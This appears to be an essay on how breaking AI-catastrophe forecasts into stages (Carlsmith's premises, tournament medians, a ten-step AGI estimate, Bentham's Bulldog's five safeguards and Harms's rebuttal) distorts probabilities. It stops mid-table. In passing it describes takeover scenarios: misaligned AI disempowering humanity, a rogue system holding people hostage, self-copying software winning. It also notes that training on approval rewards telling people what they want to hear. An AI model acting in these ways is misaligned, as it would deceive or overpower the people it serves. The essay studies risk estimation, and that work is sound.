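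The forecasters disagreed most about premise 6. Nine gave it 95% or more, and eight gave it 20% or less. Some of the low answers may come from people who ignored the condition, and others from people who think a future run by AI systems need not be bad. Carlsmith regards that as more a philosophical question than a forecast. Without premise 6, the medians multiply to 0.5%, and the May gap falls from 1.6 to 0.7. A forecaster would produce this kind of gap by assuming that permanent loss of power is a catastrophe when stating the total, but treating that as an open question when answering premise 6.

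### Asking forecasters about the fallacy

The survey ended with a question that Carlsmith's earlier reviewers had not received. After describing the multiple-stage fallacy, it asked whether each forecaster's multiplied estimate differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

The question specified a catastrophe in which all six premises are true. This excludes catastrophes that happen in other ways, so any difference a forecaster reported would be a real inconsistency. Otherwise, the question was a poor test. Forecasters answered it after working through the premises, so they had to guess what they would have said beforehand. They had also just read which direction the bias was supposed to take, and the question covered only the direction of the difference, not its size.

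Carlsmith quotes the question but doesn't report how many forecasters gave each answer. We can't infer this from their stated totals, because a forecaster whose premises multiplied to 0.3% may have reported 0.3% as her total even if she would have said 3% at the start.

### A separate question about loss of control

The superforecasters also answered a direct question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's scenario and over ten times the product of their probabilities for his premises.

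This comparison doesn't show which of the two lower figures is better, because they are for different events. The 6% covers another 130 years and includes ways of losing control that don't satisfy Carlsmith's premises. The systems are different too. The same forecasters gave an 80% chance that the advanced planning systems in his first premise would be feasible by 2070, double their figure for AGI. Carlsmith notes that these two figures are technically compatible, but questions whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

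The extra years alone could account for either result. If AGI arrives in 2055 and the danger is spread evenly from then until 2200, about a tenth of the 2.4% falls before 2070. That gives 0.25%, which agrees with the product. If instead two-fifths of the danger comes in the first fifteen years, the figure is 1%, which agrees with the direct estimate. An interviewer could have avoided this problem by asking about the same systems and end date in both questions.

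### A tournament that asked for the total and the causes

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks estimated the chance of a catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) and of extinction (the population falls below 5,000). They estimated both for individual causes and, in a separate question, for all causes together.

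Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the superforecasters' median answers for 2100. The last column is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of catastrophe.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
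| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% | 6% |
| All causes, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The total is close to the sum for catastrophe (a gap of 0.14) but about twice the sum for extinction (a gap of 0.8). The gap is larger for 2050, when the superforecasters put total extinction risk at 0.3%, while their figures for AI, nuclear war and other natural causes add up to 0.04%. The institute did not ask about pathogens for that date, but adding the full pathogen risk up to 2100 raises the sum to only 0.05%.

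The unpacking effect should have made the sum larger than the total, but it may have been weaker here because these forecasters had already thought at length about the causes. There are also good reasons for the total to be higher. It includes causes missing from the list, and the pathogen figures come from a separate survey, held after the tournament because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

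Adding medians is unreliable, just as multiplying them is. Suppose three forecasters each give a 1% risk to one cause and 0.1% to two others, but disagree about which cause is the serious one. Each forecaster's total is 1.2%, so the median total is also 1.2%, but the medians for the three causes add up to only 0.3%. The institute found that people who gave higher estimates for one risk also tended to give higher estimates for the others, which makes this example less typical, but adding the medians can still give the wrong total.

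If the table's figures came from a single forecaster, the unlisted causes would contribute 1.07 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and 0.53 points to the risk of extinction. About half of the catastrophes from these causes would then end in extinction, an implausibly high share compared with 18% for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive most disasters, and suggests that forecasters rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction because it might deliberately hunt down survivors. A few slow causes could lead to extinction without killing 10% of people in any five-year period, but it is more likely that the 1% total for extinction is too high or that the medians come from different people.

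The experts gave higher totals than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, which implies that 30% of catastrophes end in extinction. The AI experts put extinction from AI at 3%, and a comment on the announcement gives the experts' figure for nuclear war as 0.55%. These add up to 3.55%, so pathogens and all other causes would have to account for almost 2.5 percentage points to reach the 6% total. Even if they did, this would be a poor test of any one expert's coherence, because specialists in different subjects gave the figures for different causes.

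### Extinction risk if AGI arrives

After the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of extinction if AGI exists by 2070. Hadshar reports that the 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1% by 2100, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts their chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%.

These figures are consistent with the law of total probability. Futures with AGI by 2070 contribute 13% × 1%, or 0.13%. The remaining 0.095 percentage points must come from the other 87% of futures, where the risk would be about 0.11%. It makes sense for that risk to be lower but above zero, because AGI could still arrive between 2070 and 2100, and less capable systems could also be dangerous.

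However, the follow-up question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause. If the question is taken literally, the 1% should be compared with the 1% that superforecasters gave for extinction from all causes, which would imply that the arrival of AGI makes no difference to the risk of extinction. Most of the forecasters probably assumed that the question was about AI, but this can't be confirmed from the numbers.

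The 13% is also far below the 40% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave for AGI by the same year. The tournament's definition may explain part of the difference, since it required cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The tournament's forecasts also closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The two panels' forecasts differ by 1.5 in log-odds, almost as much as the gap in Good Judgment's May figures.

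### Percentages and odds

The institute found a much larger effect in a survey of the public. The median answer for the chance of human extinction was 5% when people gave it as a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they gave it as odds. These answers differ by a factor of 750,000, or 13.6 in log-odds, which is more than three times the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates.

People who think in percentages may see 1% as the natural way to say "very unlikely", while odds of one in a million call to mind lotteries and lightning. But the change of format may not explain the whole difference. One commenter on the announcement suggested that the low-probability examples in the question could have influenced answers more than the odds themselves.

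An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had views on the risks already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A critic answered that even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one seen in the public could change an estimate enormously.

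The format could also create a decomposition gap, because it may affect a total and its stages differently. Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has a 0.2% chance but never writes a percentage below 1%. Her direct estimate will be 1%, five times too high. If she then splits the event into six stages, each with a probability between 5% and 90%, she never has to write a number below 1%, and their product can come out at 0.2%. Her gap would then be 1.6, which a critic might take as evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy. Wright and his co-authors found that students were better calibrated with percentages than with odds, but the study asked about ordinary events, so an interviewer should try both formats for very small risks.

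### Later panels

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, hardly changed either side's views. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

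For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute then used a smaller panel of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The difference is 5.3 in log-odds, far larger than any gap between the totals and the parts in the tournament's medians.

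In another project, eight forecasters estimated how the answers to nearer-term questions would change their forecasts of extinction from AI. Questions developed through structured interviews with experts were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. A forecast can therefore also be divided by what people expect to learn in the next few years. A coherent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

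The Forecasting Research Institute's recurring Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses the panel's results from February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, by 2028. Good Judgment argues that the institute's summary left out much of the full report. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 AI submissions now rank above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard. Those rankings use questions that have already resolved, so they don't show whether people or AI systems are better at estimating the risk of a catastrophe decades away.

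## The ten-step estimate of transformative AI by 2043

Many AI catastrophe scenarios can't begin until AI systems can do most human work, so anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe also needs a probability for that earlier event. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on the question, and its judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, divided the event into ten steps, multiplied their probabilities and got 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, had placed well in several forecasting competitions.

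The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically valuable tasks and do them at about the cost of human labor. The paper calls this *transformative AGI* and requires large-scale use before 2043. It sets the limit at $25 an hour, including a robot body where the job needs one, so a brilliant system that costs $1,000 an hour would not count.

Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The last five steps require that disruptions, which the authors call *derailments*, do not stop progress.

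| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AI systems learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running them costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| 6. Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
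| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest value, 16%, comes from a comparison with the human brain. The authors estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second, which would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour on the best AI chips of 2023. They didn't know how much computation AGI would need, so they gave equal weight to ten levels, ranging from less than 1/100,000 of a brain's computation to more than 100,000 times as much as a brain's. They combined these levels with their forecast that chips would become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective. The 16% includes only the combinations in which AGI would cost far less than $25 an hour. In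 some others it would cost almost exactly $25, and counting those as successes would raise the probability to about 26%.

The risk of an AI catastrophe could be higher than 0.4%, which is the paper's estimate for cheap AI workers by 2043. The paper notes that an AI system would need to design a lethal virus only once, so its running cost would hardly matter. Yet it concludes that the dangers of AI are unlikely to become pressing within twenty years, which doesn't follow from a low probability of cheap AI workers.

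### A product far below the authors' intuition

The authors describe their result as "a much lower number than we otherwise intuit", so they too report a decomposition gap. They don't give a figure for their intuition, but they say they began in broad agreement with the judges. If their direct estimate was 10%, the bottom of the judges' range, the gap was 3.3 in log-odds, about twice the gap in the superforecasters' medians of May 2023.

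They decided that the product was right and their intuition wrong, because they had tried not to bias any step against AGI and some of their values seemed optimistic to them. They also think that intuition underestimates how much a long list of requirements reduces a probability, and Bar-Hillel's experiments with marbles support this.

The paper discusses the multiple-stage fallacy and uses Silver's forecast as an example. The authors say they haven't left out other routes, because their steps don't depend on any particular design for AGI. The only technology they firmly assume is semiconductor chips, and they put the chance of another technology taking over in time at about 0.3%. They also say they conditioned each step on the earlier ones. For example, they give the growth in chips and electricity a 46% chance, but would give it a much lower one if nobody had invented AGI.

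They don't deal as well with Yudkowsky's complaint about moderate probabilities. They try to avoid extreme confidence at each step unless they have a strong reason for it. For example, they find it hard to go above 80% for avoiding a derailment by war, or above 90% for avoiding one by pandemics. By being cautious about each of the ten steps, they end up 99.6% confident that transformative AI won't arrive by 2043.

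To show that their method can also produce high numbers, they repeated the estimate for 2100. They dropped the step about fast learning, because AI systems would have time to learn at human speed, and raised the other nine to between 75% and 99%. The product was 41%. This is good evidence that they will give high probabilities when they see reason to. But they describe transformative AGI by 2100 as "rather likely", and 41% is less than an even chance, so a smaller gap of the same kind may remain.

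### Disruptions and the deadline

The five derailments have a combined probability of 62%. Critics of the paper pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the first five steps, which have only a 1.06% chance of all happening by 2043. If the steps are that difficult, people who complete them in time will usually do so just before the deadline, leaving little time afterward for a war or pandemic to interfere. Spread evenly over twenty years, the 62% risk comes to just under 5% a year, or about 9% over the last two years. Counting only those two years of risk would make the total 0.96% instead of 0.4%. It could even be the full 1.06%, because once all five steps are complete, transformative AGI has essentially arrived and a later war can't prevent it.

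The authors reply that derailments act earlier. A war over Taiwan in 2030 could hold up chip production for years and push the remaining steps past 2043. On this reading, 1.06% is the chance that people would complete the five steps in time if nothing disrupted them:

P(transformative AGI by 2043) = P(on course for 2043) × P(no disruption causes a delay past 2043 | on course)

This is a valid use of the chain rule, and it makes the critics' point about late arrival support the authors' case. The authors expect that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, will probably come in the last five years. If it is on course to arrive in 2041, any event in the previous eighteen years that causes a three-year delay will make it miss the deadline.

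Each reading is coherent, but one set of probabilities can't fit both. On the authors' reading, the derailment probabilities must cover the whole period from 2023, much of it before AGI exists. Yet they raise their estimate of severe war to 40% partly because a country close to AGI might provoke its rivals to attack, and they raise the risk of regulation because thinking machines would frighten the public. These dangers are greatest when AGI is near, and they say elsewhere that the hardware for human-scale models would appear only shortly before 2043. However, they expect AGI to arrive first in a form too expensive to count as transformative, which would allow more time for such reactions.

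Another problem with the war estimate is that much of it comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories made nearly all of the most advanced chips. If the industry had massively expanded production, as step 5 assumes, it would probably depend less on Taiwan. Sanders has accepted that the estimate may be too high for this reason.

Fixing all this would not change the total much. With no derailments at all, the total is only 1.06%, which closes less than a third of the gap between 0.4% and 10%. Still, any chain with a deadline can have this problem. An estimator can avoid it by estimating when the work would finish without disruptions and how much delay disruptions would add, then counting the futures that still meet the deadline.

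### Steps that depend on the same progress

Another objection is that better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better robots all depend on the same underlying progress, so they will tend to arrive together. The authors say their conditional probabilities already allow for this.

In step 5, "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" accounts well for the dependence between its estimates. It gives a 51% chance that the industry can make enough chips and a 57% chance that it can supply enough electricity. Those figures multiply to 29%, but the paper uses 46% because a future that needs few chips also needs little electricity.

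They are less careful about how one step affects another. Step 1 assumes that developers have found algorithms that work, which presumably means that they have run them. Yet step 3 gives a 10% chance to AGI needing between 1,000 and 10,000 brains' worth of computation, which would have cost about $2.5 billion an hour in 2023. If having working algorithms rules out any requirement above one brain's worth, the probability for step 3 roughly doubles, from 16% to 31%.

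Steps 3 and 5 aren't quite consistent either. In the combinations that make up the 16%, running enough AGI to do a tenth of the world's work would take at most a few million wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. The authors gave the industry a 90% chance of supplying 1 million wafers if necessary and a 50% chance of supplying 10 million. But in step 5 they gave just as much weight to a need for 100 million or a billion, mainly because training the systems might require that many.

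The authors suggest that readers who think several steps would succeed or fail together keep the probability of the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing this for the first five steps gives 16%, or 6% after including the possible derailments. Correlation could therefore explain most of the gap between 0.4% and 10%, but it can't raise the total to near the top of the judges' range.

The list also includes five ways events could slow progress down but none in which they could speed it up. A race between countries might bring in enormous investment, or an expensive AGI might make the breakthroughs that lead to a cheap one. Such events matter because almost 99% of futures are not on course for transformative AI by 2043. If they led to it by then in only 1% of those futures, they would add a percentage point and more than triple the total. They would have to speed progress up a lot,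 though, since many of those futures would otherwise miss the deadline by decades.

### The ten steps in late 2026

Most of the evidence since 2023 concerns the first three steps. The paper cited AI's inability to reliably walk, drive or replace radiologists as a reason to doubt that developers would find the algorithms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859, in November 2026. The result makes it much harder to argue that current methods lack something essential for difficult thinking, although proving a theorem is different from driving a taxi.

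Forecasts have changed as well. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that if trends continue and nobody slows down, AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published the same month by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The event in the paper also requires millions of cheap robots, which neither of these milestones does. But with sixteen years left, the paper's 60% for the algorithms looks too low.

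The 40% for fast learning does too, at least for work done on a computer. The authors feared that AI systems might need 20 to 30 years of practice, as people do, but Anthropic released the first version of Claude only in 2023. That is still a fair worry about physical skills. In their example, an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human can.

The 16% for running costs may be the most serious underestimate. Zvi reports in *AI #188* that Google priced Gemini 4 Argon, which it presents as competitive with the best models, at $2 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $10 per million written. At that price, $25 buys 2.5 million written tokens, or nearly two million words. Prices can differ from costs, and a long task can use far more tokens than appear in the finished work. But in 2023, $25 an hour paid for only about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the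 lowest of the authors' ten levels. If a later model can do nearly all human work at today's prices, the computing power required will be close to a level they gave a 10% chance.

The evidence on chips is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, which means it more than triples each year. Even if chips triple in performance every three years, as Nvidia's roughly did from 2020 to 2023, the number of chips must be more than doubling annually. The authors gave the industry only a 5% chance of sustaining 85% annual growth in wafers for fifteen years. But AI companies can grow quickly for a while by taking factory capacity from phones and laptops, and shortages have already appeared. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports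 that the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary makes memory chips, expects demand to exceed supply by about 20% through 2030. The 46% estimate may be too low, but a few years of fast growth are not enough evidence to conclude that it is.

The other steps are largely untested. The paper calculates that factories would have to make about 40 million robots a year, and progress in mathematics reveals little about that. Pressure for regulation has grown. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres above 50 megawatts. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Neither the moratorium nor Anthropic's call is a derailment in the paper's sense, which requires a delay past 2043.

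As an illustration, raising the first three steps to 90% each increases the total from 0.4% to 7.6%. Faster progress should also make the derailments less dangerous, because transformative AGI on course for 2033 could be delayed several years and still arrive by 2043. The authors advise readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of these risks. If the combined risk fell from 62% to 30%, the total would rise from 7.6% to 14%, which is within the judges' original range.

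Nobody can score the 0.4% yet, because the deadline is still sixteen years away. If transformative AI arrives by 2043, the result will favour a forecast of 10% over one of 0.4% by 25 to 1, but if it doesn't, the result will favour the lower forecast by only 1.1 to 1. The steps are also hard to score separately. The paper has no test for when developers have found the right algorithms, and the later probabilities apply only if the earlier steps happen. If the world in 2043 has superhuman AI but few capable robots, the 0.4% will look right even if the probabilities for the first three steps were much too low.

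## A five-stage estimate of AI doom and the dispute over it

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, kills or disempowers humanity. He multiplied the chances of failure for five safeguards that would all have to fail, the same arithmetic Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used for steps that must all succeed. His estimate appeared in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI, built with anything like today's methods, would kill everyone. He thought the danger was serious but their near-certainty was unjustified.

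Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long reply that quotes the five stages. Each probability is conditional on everything higher in the list having failed.

| What could prevent doom | Chance that it does | Futures still in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| 2. Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
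| 3. More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| 4. A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| 5. They are unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages," he wrote. He accepted the criticism of Silver, because a candidate who gets through three stages will very probably get through the rest. But he didn't think that getting through the early stages towards doom made the later ones similarly likely. He thought it was far from guaranteed that everyone would die, even if people built misaligned agents and got no warning. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. For example, five safeguards that each have a 90% chance of failing will all fail only 59% of the time.

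Bentham's Bulldog's five values have a geometric mean of 48% chance of failure per stage, so his total is close to 3.1%, the chance of getting five heads in five coin tosses. Soares had complained that a cautious person ends up near this total whatever the subject. But the individual values range from 10% to 70%, and Bentham's Bulldog gave reasons for each.

### Harms's objections

Harms accused him of all three errors that Yudkowsky had described: updating too little, ignoring other routes and favouring moderate probabilities.

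The charge about updating is strongest at stage 3, which assumes that ordinary training has already failed to make AI safe. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at this stage include steering AI systems with reinforcement learning and training them in many environments, which are largely the same methods that are assumed to have failed. Harms called this double counting and asked why stages 2 and 3 were separate. Merging them would give a single stage with a 91% chance of success.

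Suppose, for illustration, that there is a two-thirds chance that making AI safe is easy, in which case any serious method has a 95% chance of working, and a one-third chance that it is hard, in which case any method has only a 20% chance. Ordinary training then has a 70% chance of working, as in stage 2. But if it fails, the problem is probably hard, and the next method's chance of working drops to 28%. Using 28% in stage 3 raises the total from 2.6% to 6.2%. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that stage 3 brings new ideas and more effort, but to justify a second 70%, these would have to fully offset the evidence from stage 2's failure that the problem is hard.

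Harms took stage 2 to refer to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. After a reader suggested that Bentham's Bulldog meant current safety methods in general, Harms acknowledged in a note that much of his criticism of stage 2 might then not hold. But the broader reading makes the double counting worse, because the failure of stage 2 then rules out more of what stage 3 relies on.

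Harms also objected to a remark that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty. Taking an outside view means estimating a probability from how broadly similar cases turned out, without going into the details. Harms imagined someone who splits the next hundred years into single years and decides that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence feels reasonable for each. Multiplying the hundred yearly chances gives a 37% chance of surviving the century, or a 63% chance of disaster.

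In that example the moderate-looking figure exaggerates the danger, because survival requires every year to go well. The result also depends on the unit of time, since a 99% chance of survival per decade implies a 10% risk over the century, while 99% per month makes disaster almost certain. Harms concluded that someone who divides the future into specific conditional cases has to think about those cases rather than fall back on a general feeling of uncertainty. This is a sound objection to any stage where Bentham's Bulldog relied on such a feeling, but he mostly argued from details.

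One of the missing routes is misuse. An AI system could obey its owners perfectly while they use it to build a biological weapon. Harms also mentions a single rogue system that holds humanity hostage even though most others are safe, a gradual loss of human influence as AI outcompetes people, and dangers nobody has thought of. Bentham's Bulldog did estimate the risk from misuse, but separately, at 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misalignment. If the two can't both happen, his total probability of doom from AI is about 10.6%, so quoting only the 2.6% leaves out most of it.

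### What the two men agreed on

While writing his reply, Harms talked to Bentham's Bulldog and restated the five stages. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the restatement was accurate, though it made several stages more demanding. Stage 1 now meant that AI would not become able to seize power before the very distant future. Stage 3 required developers to choose to use the new safety methods as well as invent them. Stage 4 required people to catch the dangerous systems, shut them down and ban them worldwide, slowing development until someone solved the safety problem.

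All five probabilities stayed the same, possibly because Bentham's Bulldog had the full requirements in mind from the start. But he was approving a paraphrase with his own numbers attached, so his approval is weak evidence that he would have given the same numbers if he had seen the new wording first.

Harms and Bentham's Bulldog also agreed about the stakes. Bentham's Bulldog thought his readers were much more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car crash, and he wanted the world to do far more about it. Harms praised him for this. The podcast Doom Debates later listed an episode in which Bentham's Bulldog discussed the estimate, including a segment on the multiple-stage objection. The host, Liron Shapira, who puts the risk at 50%, was not convinced, but he and Bentham's Bulldog agreed that a global pause might be necessary.

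### Regrouping the stages

Harms thought 60% was far too high for stage 4, and split that stage into five requirements. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He then quoted Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that several 80% chances multiply to a low number, which for five of them is about 33%.

Harms is using the method he criticised. His five requirements are not independent, since a world frightened enough to unite against AI is also more likely to win and to keep a ban in place. But Bentham's Bulldog can't easily object to a method he used himself, and the split does show that his 60% implies an average of about 90% for each requirement.

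The table shows how much the various changes matter. The last row assumes that misuse and misalignment never both cause the catastrophe.

| Change to the five-stage estimate | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Stages 2 and 3 merged at 91% | 2.6% |
| Stage 3 lowered to 28% | 6.2% |
| Stage 4 lowered to 33% | 4.3% |
| Both lowered | 10.4% |
| Original values, with 8% for misuse added | 10.6% |

Merging stages changes the final estimate only if it leads the estimator to change a value, which it might well do here. Someone who gives each of two safety methods a 70% chance of working is committed to a 91% chance that at least one works, and may not feel that confident on seeing the figure.

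Harms would keep only two stages. In the first, people might never build superintelligent AI, perhaps because a warning stops them. In the second, they have built it, but it may still turn out fine. The original 60% chance of a shutdown applies only to the 8.1% of futures in which people have built AI and failed to make it safe, so shutdowns save 4.9% of all futures. Adding the 10% in which nobody builds it gives 14.9% for the first stage. In the other 85.1%, the risk of doom is 3.0%, so the overall risk is still 2.6%.

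The two-stage version makes the disagreement easier to see. If people build superintelligent AI and never shut it down, Bentham's Bulldog is committed to 97% confidence that misalignment won't destroy humanity. Harms thinks that anyone who puts the risk below 5% once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed. The best test of the five-stage estimate would have been to ask Bentham's Bulldog how confident he was that humanity would survive misalignment in that case, before he worked through the stages. If he had said 85%, his direct estimate would have conflicted with the 97% implied by his stages, and the five-stage list would have obscured that conflict.

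Most of Harms's objections would apply however the stages were grouped, because they concern how AI development would go. He doubts that training on human approval produces good values, since it also rewards telling people what they want to hear. He expects governments to respond to an AI disaster by racing to build their own systems, and sees no reason why software that can copy itself and earn money could not win. He calls the dispute over training the hardest to resolve.

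### Survival stories and the case for a substantial risk

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use almost the same list to argue in the other direction in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal Philosophy of AI. They describe four ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years. Scientific obstacles may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau). If powerful systems are built, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

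They compare survival to a series of up to four coin tosses, each with its own bias. One head is enough to save humanity, and the next toss takes place only if the last one came up tails. They invent several characters to show how much the biases matter:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
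| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Every row uses the same stages, but the total probability of destruction ranges from one in ten thousand to about two in three, a difference of 9.9 in log-odds. The paper describes the optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that figure is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival (99.99%) is only about three times the pessimist's (34.4%).

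Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that even if the two plateaus together had as much as an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight would have to work at least 75% of the time in the remaining futures to keep the overall risk below 5%. They consider this a lot to expect, given the obstacles each faces. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate requires a higher success rate. He gives only a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence, so his later stages must save humanity in 97% of the other futures.

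The two estimates are closer than the conclusions drawn from them. The moderate optimist's 6.25% and Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% differ by 0.9 in log-odds, and a fifth step at 50% would reduce the 6.25% to 3.1%. The conclusions differ mainly because the two sides are arguing against different people. The philosophers are answering people who dismiss the risk, and 6% is alarmingly high compared with that view. Bentham's Bulldog was answering two authors who think doom is nearly certain, so 2.6% is very low by comparison.

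The paper's 5% also depends on having just four stories. In a commentary in the same journal, Leonard Dung points out that leaving out any way of surviving makes the estimate too high. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Adding this as a fifth story with a 20% chance of success would lower the moderate optimist's estimate to exactly 5%, and a higher chance would lower it further. Dung thinks an entry for "all other ways to survive" would not help much, because nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. The mechanics who saw the pruned fault tree had the same difficulty.

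Dung proposes using both methods. A list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on the risk, while a list of routes to destruction, such as Carlsmith's, gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Carlsmith's revised estimate of over 10% by 2070 is well above Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% for all time, so they can't both be right if they mean roughly the same event. But the estimates come from different people, so the conflict doesn't show that either person is inconsistent. Dung's test would be more informative if one person made both lists.

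A list of safeguards gives an upper bound on the probability of doom only if each safeguard would guarantee survival if it works. Bentham's Bulldog's list doesn't meet this condition for AI risk as a whole, because people could still misuse a system that is safe by the standards of stage 2.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their figure is an upper bound, and they are willing to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. They doubt that the estimate is much too high, because someone who lists the obvious reasons why a friend might miss a party (illness, a better party, no babysitter) will usually have included the real one. The comparison is a little generous, since we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

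### One blogger's change from 2.76% to 17.42%

The blogger Liam Robins estimated the probability of AI doom twice, fourteen months apart, using the same list of eleven claims from Liron Shapira. Any one of the claims might be a reason not to expect doom. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), he gave most of them a probability. He went through the list again in August 2026 and arrived at a figure more than six times as high in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

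The posts give different values for four of the probabilities. The last column shows the effect, in percentage points, of each change on the risk calculated from the claims. The changes are applied in row order.

| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | +6.9 |
| Human-level AI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% | +4.4 |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% | +5.0 |
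| People will identify and stop a misaligned AI | 20% | 30% | −4.7 |

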